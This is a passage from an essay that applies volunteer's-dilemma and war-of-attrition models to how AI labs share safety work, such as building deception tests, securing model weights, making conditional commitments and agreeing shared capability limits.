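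Private costs are most likely to help when a lab would do most of the work anyway. Anthropic used Petri on its own models, so releasing it to others may have added little to the cost of building it. Costs close to zero are plausible for tools like this, and more labs should mean a better chance that one of them publishes something useful. Building a difficult test from scratch is more like the example with costs between 0.4 and 0.6. Labs' costs also tend to move together, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy similar chips. The cut-off rule assumes that costs are independent, so it probably overstates the chance that an extra lab will have unusually low costs.

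### A lab that gains enough to act alone

In a 1965 passage that *Let George Do It* quotes, the economist Mancur Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of the best supply of a collective good. He made an exception for privileged groups.

If only one member gains enough to provide the good alone, there is no dilemma. Suppose the test is still worth 10 to each lab and would cost Lab A 2, but would now cost Lab B 12 and Lab C 15. Labs B and C would never build it, and if Lab A knows that, it has no reason to wait for them. If Lab B's cost falls to 9, Lab A can hope that Lab B will build the test. In the mixed equilibrium between them, Lab A builds it only 10% of the time, and neither lab builds it 18% of the time. Diekmann accordingly gives a privileged group in which two or more members each gain enough to provide the good alone as an example of a volunteer's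 dilemma.

A lab well ahead of its rivals may be the only one able to study a danger that appears first in its most capable model. It will do the work if the danger threatens its own business enough. As rivals catch up, they become able to study the danger too, and the leader may start to wait for them. It has less reason to wait if its costs are still clearly the lowest, and in the experiments most people in that position did volunteer. The risk that no lab does the work is greatest when several labs have similar costs, or when none of them can tell whose cost is lowest.

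## Waiting for another developer to go first

In the game so far, each lab decides only once. A real lab that holds back this month can still build the deception test next month, after seeing whether a rival has done so. Waiting gives rivals a chance to act first, but all the labs go without the test in the meantime. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Everyone loses something while the waiting lasts, and the first to give in takes a further loss that the others avoid. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974. Shapira and Eshel apply it to a group under constant threat of death, whose members' losses mount until one takes a risk to stop the threat.

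### How long identical labs wait

Suppose the test costs c = 12 to build, and each month without it costs every lab d = 1. The losses continue until somebody builds it, so a lab with no rivals would build it immediately. When there are rivals, the symmetric equilibrium requires each lab to be indifferent between building now and waiting slightly longer. Lecture notes by Bulow set out the argument for two players. Waiting costs d per month, and it saves c if one of the other n − 1 labs acts in that time. If each lab acts at a rate of λ per month, then

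(n − 1) × λ × c = d, and therefore λ = d/((n − 1)c).

Together the n labs act at a rate of nλ, and the average time until the first one acts is 1 divided by that rate:

expected delay = (n − 1)c/(nd).

| Number of labs | Expected delay | Chance of no test after 12 months | Chance of no test after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 14% | 2% |
| 4 | 9 months | 26% | 7% |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 33% | 11% |

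One of the labs always builds the test eventually, so the harm is the delay. The expected delay stays below c/d, which is 12 months here, however many labs there are.

Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, derives the general version of this equilibrium and finds that the losses from delay cancel everything the players hoped to gain by waiting. With two labs, each loses an average of 6 from the delay and 6 from the one-in-two chance of having to build the test. With ten labs, each loses an average of 10.8 from the delay and 1.2 from the one-in-ten chance of having to build. In both cases, a lab's expected loss is 12, the same as if it had built the test on the first day. Ten labs together lose an average of 120, whereas choosing a single builder at the start would have limited their combined loss to 12.

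There are also equilibria with no delay. If one lab expects the others to wait at least 12 months, it does best to build immediately, and the others do best to wait. As before, the difficulty is deciding which lab builds immediately.

When the labs' costs differ and both labs know it, the lab with the higher cost is more likely to go first, the same perverse effect as in the one-off game. Suppose the test would cost Lab A 6 to build and Lab B 12. Lab A must act at a rate of 1/12 per month to keep Lab B indifferent between acting and waiting, and Lab B must act at a rate of 1/6 to keep Lab A indifferent. Lab B therefore goes first two-thirds of the time. Jeroen Weesie of Utrecht University reached a similar result in 1993 for Diekmann's drowning example, in which bystanders who cannot swim are more likely to attempt the rescue than those who can.

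### When a larger group shortens the wait

The perverse order disappears if each lab knows only its own cost. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies this case, with players who value a public good less the later it arrives. The player with the lowest cost acts first, because it gains the least by leaving the job to others.

The same reasoning works with a fixed monthly loss. As time passes without a test, the labs learn that none of their rivals has a very low cost. Let F(x) be the probability that a lab's cost is below x, and f(x) the density of costs at x. If T(x) is how long a lab with cost x waits, indifference requires

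T′(x) = (n − 1) × x × f(x) / (d × (1 − F(x))).

The factor n − 1 makes every lab's wait proportional to its number of rivals. If all costs between 0 and 24 are equally likely, a lab with a cost of 6 waits 0.9 months when it has one rival, 3.6 months when it has four and 8.1 months when it has nine. In *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg likewise find that a member with a given cost is more reluctant to act in a larger group.

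However, a larger group is more likely to include a lab with a very low cost. The table shows the expected delay in months for three ranges of cost, each averaging 12.

| Number of labs | Every cost is 12 | Costs from 10 to 14 | Costs from 0 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Adding labs lengthens the wait when their costs are similar and shortens it when some costs could be close to zero. In very large groups, the expected wait approaches the lowest possible cost divided by d, which is 10 months in the middle column and zero in the last. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, too, someone provides the good almost immediately when the population is very large.

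In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) compared games in which players know one another's costs and benefits with games in which they don't. He found that this uncertainty can make a player more likely to volunteer, and that with enough of it, a larger group can be more likely to produce the collective good.

### Reputation and silence

Labs also have some idea of which rivals care most about a danger. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Multiplayer War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Information*, extend Bliss and Nalebuff's model to players with different reputations. One player may provide the public good immediately. If no one does, only two players might act at first, and others become potential providers one by one as the wait continues. A player acts sooner if it is less patient, has a lower cost, or has a reputation for valuing the good highly.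 Reputation has this effect regardless of how much the player actually values the good, so a lab known for taking safety seriously may go first even on a task it values no more than its rivals do.

As they wait, labs also learn something about whether their rivals are able to act. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, assumes that each player might be unable to volunteer, for reasons it cannot prove to the others. The longer nobody acts, the more likely it seems that the others can't. Suppose two labs each have a 10% chance of lacking the staff to build the test, with c at 12 and d at 1 as before. Any lab that can build the test will do so within about 28 months, because by then it would be sure that its rival could not. Kambe also finds that adding a player can raise the chance that somebody volunteers immediately, even if the new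 player would probably wait at first.

### Bystanders against the clock

In Campos-Mercade's experiment, a victim lost a point every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to help. This was a war of attrition with a 20-second limit, and Campos-Mercade models each second as a small volunteer's dilemma. A bystander who values the victim's points as much as their own gains 5 points if somebody else helps now, because the victim keeps 1 point and the bystander avoids giving up 4 to help a second later. The cost-benefit ratio is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The model predicts that each member of a pair will help with a probability of 20% per second, and each member of a group of four with a probability of 7%. The victim's chance of being helped each second is then 36% with a pair and 26% with a group of four.

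Bystanders chose to wait longer in larger groups, but victims were no worse off. The next table gives results from the rounds in which people chose their waiting times in advance.

| Number of bystanders | Victims who got help | Average wait, counting no help as 20 seconds | Average wait of victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 2 | 93% | 4.2 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
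| 4 | 98% | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

Victims with two or four bystanders were significantly more likely to get help than victims with one. Their average wait was also shorter, but not significantly so, and only because the average counts victims who never got help as waiting 20 seconds. Among victims who got help, those with one bystander got it fastest. The overall pattern was similar when people played in real time.

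The model wrongly predicts how often victims get no help because it assumes that everyone is willing to help. About 30% of the bystanders never helped, and they were mostly the same people each time. Those who refused when alone also refused in 87% of their decisions in groups, compared with 16% for everybody else. If 30% of people are unwilling, the chance that a victim meets only unwilling bystanders is 30% with one bystander, 9% with two and 0.8% with four. The actual shares of victims who got no help were close, at 25%, 7% and 2%. The result is probably not due to some people liking to be the one who helps, a motive discussed in *Let George Do It*, because no participant always helped immediately.

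The longer waits in larger groups suggest free-riding more than a weaker sense of duty. In a simulation that fits this reading, Campos-Mercade assumed that 70% of people were willing to help and behaved strategically. The simulated waiting times were much like the real ones, even though the simulated people felt no less duty in larger groups.

Delay is harder to interpret at an AI lab. A lab that publishes a test late may have spent the time building it. Even a lab with no rivals should wait if better tools cut the cost of building the test by more than 1 a month. Stronger evidence of free-riding would be a lab starting work soon after learning that its rivals won't, because a lab that felt no responsibility would have no reason to change its plans.

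### Known deadlines

A known end date can, in theory, remove the delay. Suppose the test will be useless after 36 months, and that building it would cost Lab A 6 and Lab B 12. Lab B will not build it after month 24, because fewer than 12 months of losses would be left to avoid. If there is still no test by then, Lab A knows Lab B won't build one, so it builds one itself. Lab B can foresee this, so from month 12 it would rather wait for Lab A than build the test itself. Lab A therefore has no reason to wait beyond month 12 either. Repeating the argument shows that Lab A builds the test immediately.

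People do not seem to reason this way. *Volunteering a Public Service* tested a war of attrition for which theory makes a single prediction of this kind, and the results contradicted the idea that participants saw the predicted play as obvious. In *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) gave everybody the same cost and made the payoffs shrink over time. Their groups of nine mostly failed to settle on one person to volunteer immediately, but people volunteered earlier on average than the theory predicted, and more readily when the cost was low. They also differed widely in how much they free-rode.

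How long people wait to volunteer may depend on who else benefits. Lin and Wang (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, found that people were more willing to volunteer when paired with a computer than with another person. They attribute the difference to envy of a partner who benefits without volunteering.

If waiting carries no penalty until the deadline, nobody has a reason to act early. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, put 150 students in Pittsburgh into new groups of three for each of ten rounds. Each group had two minutes to find a volunteer. A volunteer received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each, but if nobody volunteered, all three received $1. Groups found a volunteer 84% of the time, and two-thirds of the volunteers acted in the last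 two seconds. In theory, the game reduces to a single simultaneous choice in the final second, and in the symmetric equilibrium groups succeed only 54% of the time.

The groups succeeded less often with practice, in 88% of the first five rounds and 80% of the last five. Women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times, but in single-sex sessions men and women volunteered equally often. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the gap probably came from a belief that women would volunteer more.

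### Why the last moment may be too late

The 84% success rate depended on a visible clock, a task that took one click, and a loss of a dollar if the group failed, and safety work often has none of these.

Labs may not know when a danger will arrive. Suppose an accident that would cost each lab b = 60 is equally likely to happen in any month, and that building the test for c = 12 would prevent it. Let h be the monthly risk. A lab that waits risks losing 60 instead of 12, which costs it h(b − c) per month, and it saves c if a rival acts. For the lab to be indifferent, its rivals must act at a combined rate of h(b − c)/c. All n labs then act at n/(n − 1) times that rate. Comparing this with h gives

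chance that the accident comes first = (n − 1)r/(n − r),

where r = c/b = 0.2. That is 11% for two labs, 16% for four and 18% for ten. If the labs had to decide once and for all at the start, the chance of having no volunteer would be 4%, 12% and 17%. Being able to wait makes failure more likely, especially with only two labs.

The monthly risk h does not appear in the formula. If the risk doubles and every lab knows it, the labs act twice as fast, and the chance of being too late stays the same. But if they think the risk is half its true level, they act too slowly, and the chance of an accident rises to 20% with two labs and 31% with ten.

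The research itself can take years, which adds to the delay. At a risk of 2% a month, there is a 38% chance of an accident before a two-year project is finished, even if a lab starts immediately. If the labs first spend a year waiting for one another, that chance rises to 52%. A known deadline wouldn't solve this problem, because the labs might not realise how long the work would take until it was too late to finish in time.

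Long projects also weaken the main advantage of a game played over time, that players can see when somebody has volunteered. Weesie shows that players who cannot observe one another effectively choose simultaneously, and each volunteers either immediately or not at all. If a lab starts a two-year project in secret, its rivals have no reason to stop waiting or to avoid duplicating the work. Announcing the project would inform them, but they might then rely on a lab that later gives up.

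In the basic war of attrition, a late volunteer still ends the losses for good, so waiting causes harm only until someone volunteers. That would be roughly true of a flaw that makes chatbots give bad advice until somebody finds a way to detect it, but if a thief had already copied a dangerous model's weights, a test built afterwards could not get the copy back. In Babcock and colleagues' experiment, a group that failed lost its bonus for that round, and its members started afresh moments later.

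## Promises, recognition and conditional commitments

A lab that intends to build the deception test can spare its rivals some waiting by telling them. How much they should rely on this depends on how the lab signals its intent. It can simply state its intent, which costs nothing. It can spend money in a way that would make little sense if it were unwilling to build the test, such as by hiring a team to study deception. Or it can promise to act only if other labs do. The rivals' best response also depends on whether the task needs one lab or all of them.

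| Signal | What rivals learn | Best response if one lab is enough | Best response if every lab must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement of intent** | The lab's plan, provided that it has no reason to lie | Hold back if the lab is reliable enough | Act if the remaining labs also seem likely to |
| **Costly act** | That the lab values the task, or can now finish it cheaply | Hold back | Act more readily |
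| **Conditional promise** | What the lab will do if others act, but not whether it would act alone | Decide as if it had made no promise | Make the same promise |

### When an announcement is believable

Suppose the test is worth 10 to each of three labs and costs 5 to build. If the labs can't communicate, then in the symmetric equilibrium no lab builds it 35% of the time, and each lab's expected payoff is 5. Now suppose only Lab A can make an announcement.

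If Lab A says it will build the test and the other labs believe it, they won't build it themselves, so Lab A's best choice is to keep its word. A lab that secretly planned not to build the test would not want to say this, because its rivals wouldn't build it either and there would be no test. The announcement is therefore believable even though making it does not itself affect Lab A's payoff.

Lab A can do better by announcing that it won't build. Labs B and C then act as if they were the only two labs, and each builds with probability 0.5. At least one of them builds the test 75% of the time, so Lab A expects 7.5 from holding back and only 5 from building, which makes this announcement believable too. The announcement also helps a little, because it lowers the chance of having no test from 35% to 25%. With five labs, it would lower that chance only from 42% to 40%.

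In *More than words*, Feldhaus and Stauf (2016) argue that an announcement by one player is likely to lead to an equilibrium in which the announcer holds back and the others all volunteer with the same probability. They assume that people tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying, and cite experiments in which people were reluctant to lie even when lying would have benefited them.

Announcements are less believable when every contribution adds something. *The efficacy of cheap talk in collective action problems* explains that participants then want to say whatever would make others contribute most. When extra contributions may be worthless, participants share an interest in avoiding wasted effort. A lab's statement that it is building a test should therefore carry more weight than its statement about how many incident reports it will add to a shared pool.

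A lab with an obvious advantage can't avoid the work by saying it won't build the test. If everyone knows that the test would cost Lab A only 2, its rivals should not believe such a statement. If they did believe it and each built with probability 0.5, Lab A would get 8 by building and an average of 7.5 by holding back, so it would build anyway.

### What people did with announcements

Feldhaus and Stauf compared a volunteer's dilemma without communication with one in which a randomly chosen player could first tell the others whether she intended to volunteer. These announcements were not binding, but players departed from them in only 4.5% of cases. Senders took a few rounds to move towards the theoretically favoured announcement. After the tenth round, the halfway point, the players who in theory should choose at random split 45%, close to the predicted 50%.

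The announcements changed what both senders and receivers did, and groups earned more, though the evidence for higher earnings is modest. The gain was statistically significant when Feldhaus and Stauf combined all the rounds with communication, but not when they looked separately at the rounds in which the sender promised to volunteer and those in which she declined to.

Labs tend to announce what they will do, but in theory it can also be useful to announce what they won't. A lab that publicly ruled out working on a particular danger would let its rivals know not to wait for it. The lab might also look irresponsible, which may be why such statements are uncommon. In a footnote, Feldhaus and Stauf consider a sender who declines to volunteer and names another player to do it. They expect the named player to accept, since volunteering would give that player the same expected payoff as choosing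 at random.

### How reliable a promise has to be

When one developer promises to do a task and the others believe it, they have a reason to stop working on it, which avoids duplicated work. If the developer then doesn't keep the promise, nobody is left working on the task.

Suppose Lab A has promised to build the test but might not manage it. A rival that relies on the promise gets b times the chance that Lab A delivers, while a rival that builds gets b − c. A rival therefore holds back whenever the chance that Lab A delivers is above 1 − r. With r at 0.5, a promise only slightly more likely than not to be kept stops every other lab from building. If Lab A delivers 55% of the time, the test goes unbuilt 45% of the time, compared with 35% if Lab A had said nothing.

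With three labs, Lab A's promise does more good than harm only if Lab A keeps it at least 65% of the time. The threshold is 75% with two labs and 58% with five. Each threshold equals the success rate that the labs would achieve without any promise.

Promises would easily meet this standard if labs broke them at the same rate as players broke their announcements in Feldhaus and Stauf's experiment. But those players only had to make a choice moments after announcing it. A lab that promises a two-year project may lose the researchers who were to run it, or its managers may move them to a product. If each month without a test costs every lab 1 and building the test costs 12, a lab that drops the project after a year has cost each rival 12, as much as building the test would have. Publishing partial results would let rivals notice sooner that the work had stalled.

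### What a costly act shows

Starting work on a test can be a more convincing commitment than announcing one. Suppose Lab A spends 3 of the 5 needed for the test on staff and data before its rivals decide. It needs only 2 more to finish, so it would now hold back only if it were at least 80% sure that another lab would build the test. Its rivals can therefore reasonably leave the test to Lab A. This gives a lab that hopes to free-ride a reason to hide how willing it is to build the test. Similarly, in a war of attrition, a lab known to care about a danger can end up doing the work.

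When every lab must act, a lab benefits from showing that it is willing to. In the earlier example of model weights, protection costs each lab 4 and is worth 10 to each if all three protect theirs. A lab should therefore protect its weights if it believes there is at least a 40% chance that both others will. If each lab gives each rival an independent 60% chance of acting, the chance that both will act is only 36%, so every lab leaves its weights exposed. If Lab A visibly protects its own, Lab B's only uncertainty is about Lab C, and a 60% chance is above the 40% threshold. Lab C reasons the same way about Lab B, so all three labs protect their weights.

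### People who want to be the one who helps

The theory so far assumes that everybody would rather somebody else did the work. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who prefer to do it themselves. They put participants in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. If anybody volunteered to give up $1 (or $4 in some sessions), the unlucky member would receive as much as the volunteer had left. Only the first volunteer paid, with ties broken at random.

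Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer, and could also ask the computer to volunteer them at the first or the last possible instant. They did not find out whether anyone else had volunteered. Someone who wants to be the helper should choose the first instant, while someone who would help only if nobody else did should choose the last. In half the sessions, the experimenters announced at the end who had paid, but they never named the people who had held back.

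| Cost and recognition | Wanted to be the one to help | Refused even as the only possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| **$1, anonymous** | 22% | 21% |
| **$1, recognised** | 36% | 17% |
| **$4, anonymous** | 15% | 40% |
| **$4, recognised** | 19% | 42% |

Recognition made a significant difference at the lower cost, but at the higher cost the increase was only four percentage points, and recognition did not reduce refusals. In the model that Bergstrom and colleagues use, people want to be the helper if the satisfaction of helping is worth at least what it costs them, and recognition adds to that satisfaction. Their results suggest that being named was worth more than a dollar to some people but rarely made up for losing four dollars.

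The share of people who volunteered at the first instant did not vary significantly with group size, so large groups have a good chance of including such a person. If people are drawn independently, a group of five potential helpers includes at least one immediate volunteer 71% of the time at the lower cost without recognition and 89% with it. At the higher cost, the figures are 56% and 65%.

Some people who volunteered immediately still hoped someone else would pay. The experimenters asked volunteers whose money to take if another person had offered at the same moment. In three of the four conditions, over three-quarters of those who had volunteered at the first instant said their own. In the fourth, which combined the higher cost with recognition, about half preferred that the other person pay. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that these people thought offering immediately was the right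 thing to do, even if they hoped not to pay. Some labs may make announcements for a similar reason.

Participants' behaviour outside the laboratory was also related to when they volunteered. Those who had joined a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant, although there were only 23 of them and the result narrowly missed significance. Blood donors were no more likely to volunteer at the first instant but were 10 percentage points more likely to do so at the last. A record of personal sacrifice may indicate whether someone will step forward unprompted or only when nobody else does. The same could be true of labs, and rivals can safely stop work only if the lab they are relying on steps forward.

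### Does reputation work this way for labs?

A good reputation can lower the net cost of safety work. If building the test earns a lab goodwill worth 2, the net cost falls from 5 to 3. Among three identical labs, the chance that nobody builds the test then falls from 35% to 16%. Goodwill worth more than 5 would remove the dilemma, as would any other private reward larger than the cost.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a reward of this kind in hiring. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he reports, almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media, and calls the result a "Race to the Top". Amodei has an interest in this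 account and gives no figures for how often rivals changed their practices, but the mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers.

Bergstrom and colleagues rewarded one helper, whereas the job market can reward every company that adopts a practice. Rewarding every adopter suits work that each lab must do for itself, such as securing its weights. It might also lead several labs to build overlapping versions of the deception test so that each has something to show recruits. This duplication would be wasteful, but it would reduce the chance that no lab builds the test.

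Investors don't necessarily punish caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying its next model. A single rise is weak evidence, because investors may have learned other things from the announcement. Nolan also notes growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety. A lab can therefore gain standing with investors while losing it among the people most likely to notice whether its safety measures are any good.

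According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, voluntary safety policies written by AI companies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a company adopts a sensible practice early, the law may therefore later require its rivals to do the same, which would reduce the company's competitive disadvantage.

Criticising labs that do nothing can also work, but it suits some tasks better than others. Bergstrom and colleagues cite an experiment by Samek and Sheremeta in which five people contributed to a public good. Contributions rose when the experimenters identified the two lowest contributors, but not when they identified the two highest. In a weakest-link task such as security, naming the weakest labs would put pressure on those that most need to improve. But once one lab has built a deception test, it would make no sense to name the labs that haven't.

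### Promises that depend on other labs

Suppose each of the three labs promises to protect its weights as soon as all three have signed the same promise. Signing carries no risk, because no lab has to act if one refuses. If all three sign, each gets 6 instead of 0, and none can gain by breaking the promise, because it would lose the whole benefit if even one model were exposed.

The wording matters because if each lab instead promises to act once the others have acted, all three can wait forever without breaking a promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise can start cooperation, but only detection and some penalty can maintain it.

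A promise to build the deception test only if other labs build it makes no sense. If nobody builds the test, the promise requires nothing, even though any lab would gain 5 by building it alone. If somebody builds it, keeping the promise means paying for a second test that adds nothing. Three labs could all make the promise and appear cooperative while the test remains unbuilt.

A more useful promise would be to build the test if no other lab has started by a certain date, though this can still cause delay. In the earlier war of attrition, with building costs of 12 and losses of 1 a month, it takes an average of eight months for one of three labs to volunteer. Suppose one lab promises to build the test in ten months, when its researchers become free. The others will wait, because ten months of losses cost them less than building. The test is then certain to arrive, but two months later than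 the average without the promise. A promise to build it within eight months would not lengthen the average wait.

### Anthropic's commitments about its rivals

Anthropic's safety policy has moved from unconditional promises towards conditional ones. According to GovAI, the version adopted in September 2023 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026 and last updated that July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

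Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. The argument is strongest for weakest-link tasks, where a lone lab bears the burden of caution without removing the danger, and weaker where each careful lab reduces the total harm.

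An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| **It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will** | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
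| **There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind** | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| **A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

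Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead resembles the pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader can limit the risk on its own until its rival catches up. The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the promise about weights. The commitment to adopt a better protection covers the stage when one lab's invention reaches the others.

Neither commitment to delay applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them lacks strong protections. This situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but a rival can't tell from the policy whether it would actually pause. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If two labs had the same matching clause, each could fail to find strong evidence about the other, and neither would have to delay.

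Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic plans to do much of the work that one lab can do for everyone, including running ambitious security research projects and publishing reports on the risks of its models. It also hopes to influence the industry partly by solving open technical problems. This fits the theory, because waiting for other labs to join would only delay such work. However, Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety plans as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments, so a rival that stopped its own research because Anthropic had set a goal might be relying on a weaker promise than it thought.

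The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, which could leave other labs no time to prepare. Advance notice would protect them better, just as it would if a lab were abandoning the deception test.

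### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to what they build. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

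Taken alone, that declaration requires no sacrifice, and nobody can test it yet. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The declaration would mean more as a promise that took effect when rivals signed it. Such a promise suits a shared limit because one lab that ignored the limit could undo much of the benefit. But a lab that secretly passed the limit might also take the lead, so signatories would need a way to check on one another.

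The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before further training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes the plan, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, outlined on 22 November. OpenAI calculates perplexity on private computer code that it keeps out of training, and uses its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when prediction is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76.

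On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied with the company's own loss figures and explained why they could not be compared directly with OpenAI's. Each lab measures the loss on its own code, so the same number can mean different things at different labs. Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. The Rupture Brief notes that this gap opened after the stage of training that the loss measures.

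Kaplan's objections are about whether a lab could tell that the others had met the condition. If a lab can satisfy the agreed measure while its models become much more capable, its rivals learn little from its score. His post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the labs, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. In the weights example, each lab needed a 40% chance that both rivals would act. Raising its confidence in each rival from 60% to 70% would raise the chance that both act from 36% to 49%, which is enough. Evaluators who could see how each lab trained its models might raise confidence by that much, even if they could not detect every breach.

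A shared limit would also create a task that one lab could do for all the others. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, which would require new monitoring methods. If one lab published a method that was good enough, its rivals could use it on their own models and pass the limit too, so each lab would have a reason to wait for another to do the research. The limit would make this research more valuable to every lab, which lowers r, but the agreement would not settle which lab should do it.

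## What AI labs have done and whether it fits the model

The volunteer's dilemma predicts a shortage of safety work, and it predicts that a lab will do less when it expects a rival to act than when it expects to be the only one. Most of the public evidence is about how much safety work labs do, and their reasons are harder to observe. Evidence of a shortage is not enough to show that the model fits, because other explanations predict a shortage too.

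### How much safety work labs do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, though the panel criticised its military work. The industry as a whole did badly on "existential" threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

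The index measures how closely each company's practices match what its panel considers good conduct. A low grade for something every lab must do itself, such as securing its weights, is concerning whatever the other labs do, but a low grade for research that another lab has already published may be harmless. The poor results on existential threats look most like a task nobody volunteered for, but the results would be the same if labs were racing each other, doubted the danger, or did not know how to remove it.

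Leading AI companies have also quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to a third-party review described in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Free-riding is a poor explanation for several companies loosening the rules for their own models, though it might explain why one company would drop a task that others were covering.

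Counts of safety papers are flawed in a different way, because they include work the labs needed anyway and leave out work the labs keep private.

Labs have disclosed a few figures on staff and computing power. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

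Neither figure gives the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety. Anthropic's figure shows a change but not the total, and OpenAI's covers only the workloads it monitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number.

Even a precise figure for safety researchers' share of staff could mislead. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers among 1,000 employees, then doubles the number of safety researchers and triples everyone else. Their share falls from 10% to about 7%, although twice as many people now work on safety. No share, count or grade can show by itself that labs do too little, because that depends on the value of the work they have left undone.

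### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and Rojas quotes Amodei as expecting it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

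*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks would halve a three-month lead.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Research and development did not stop, so much of the work that leads to those capabilities continued.

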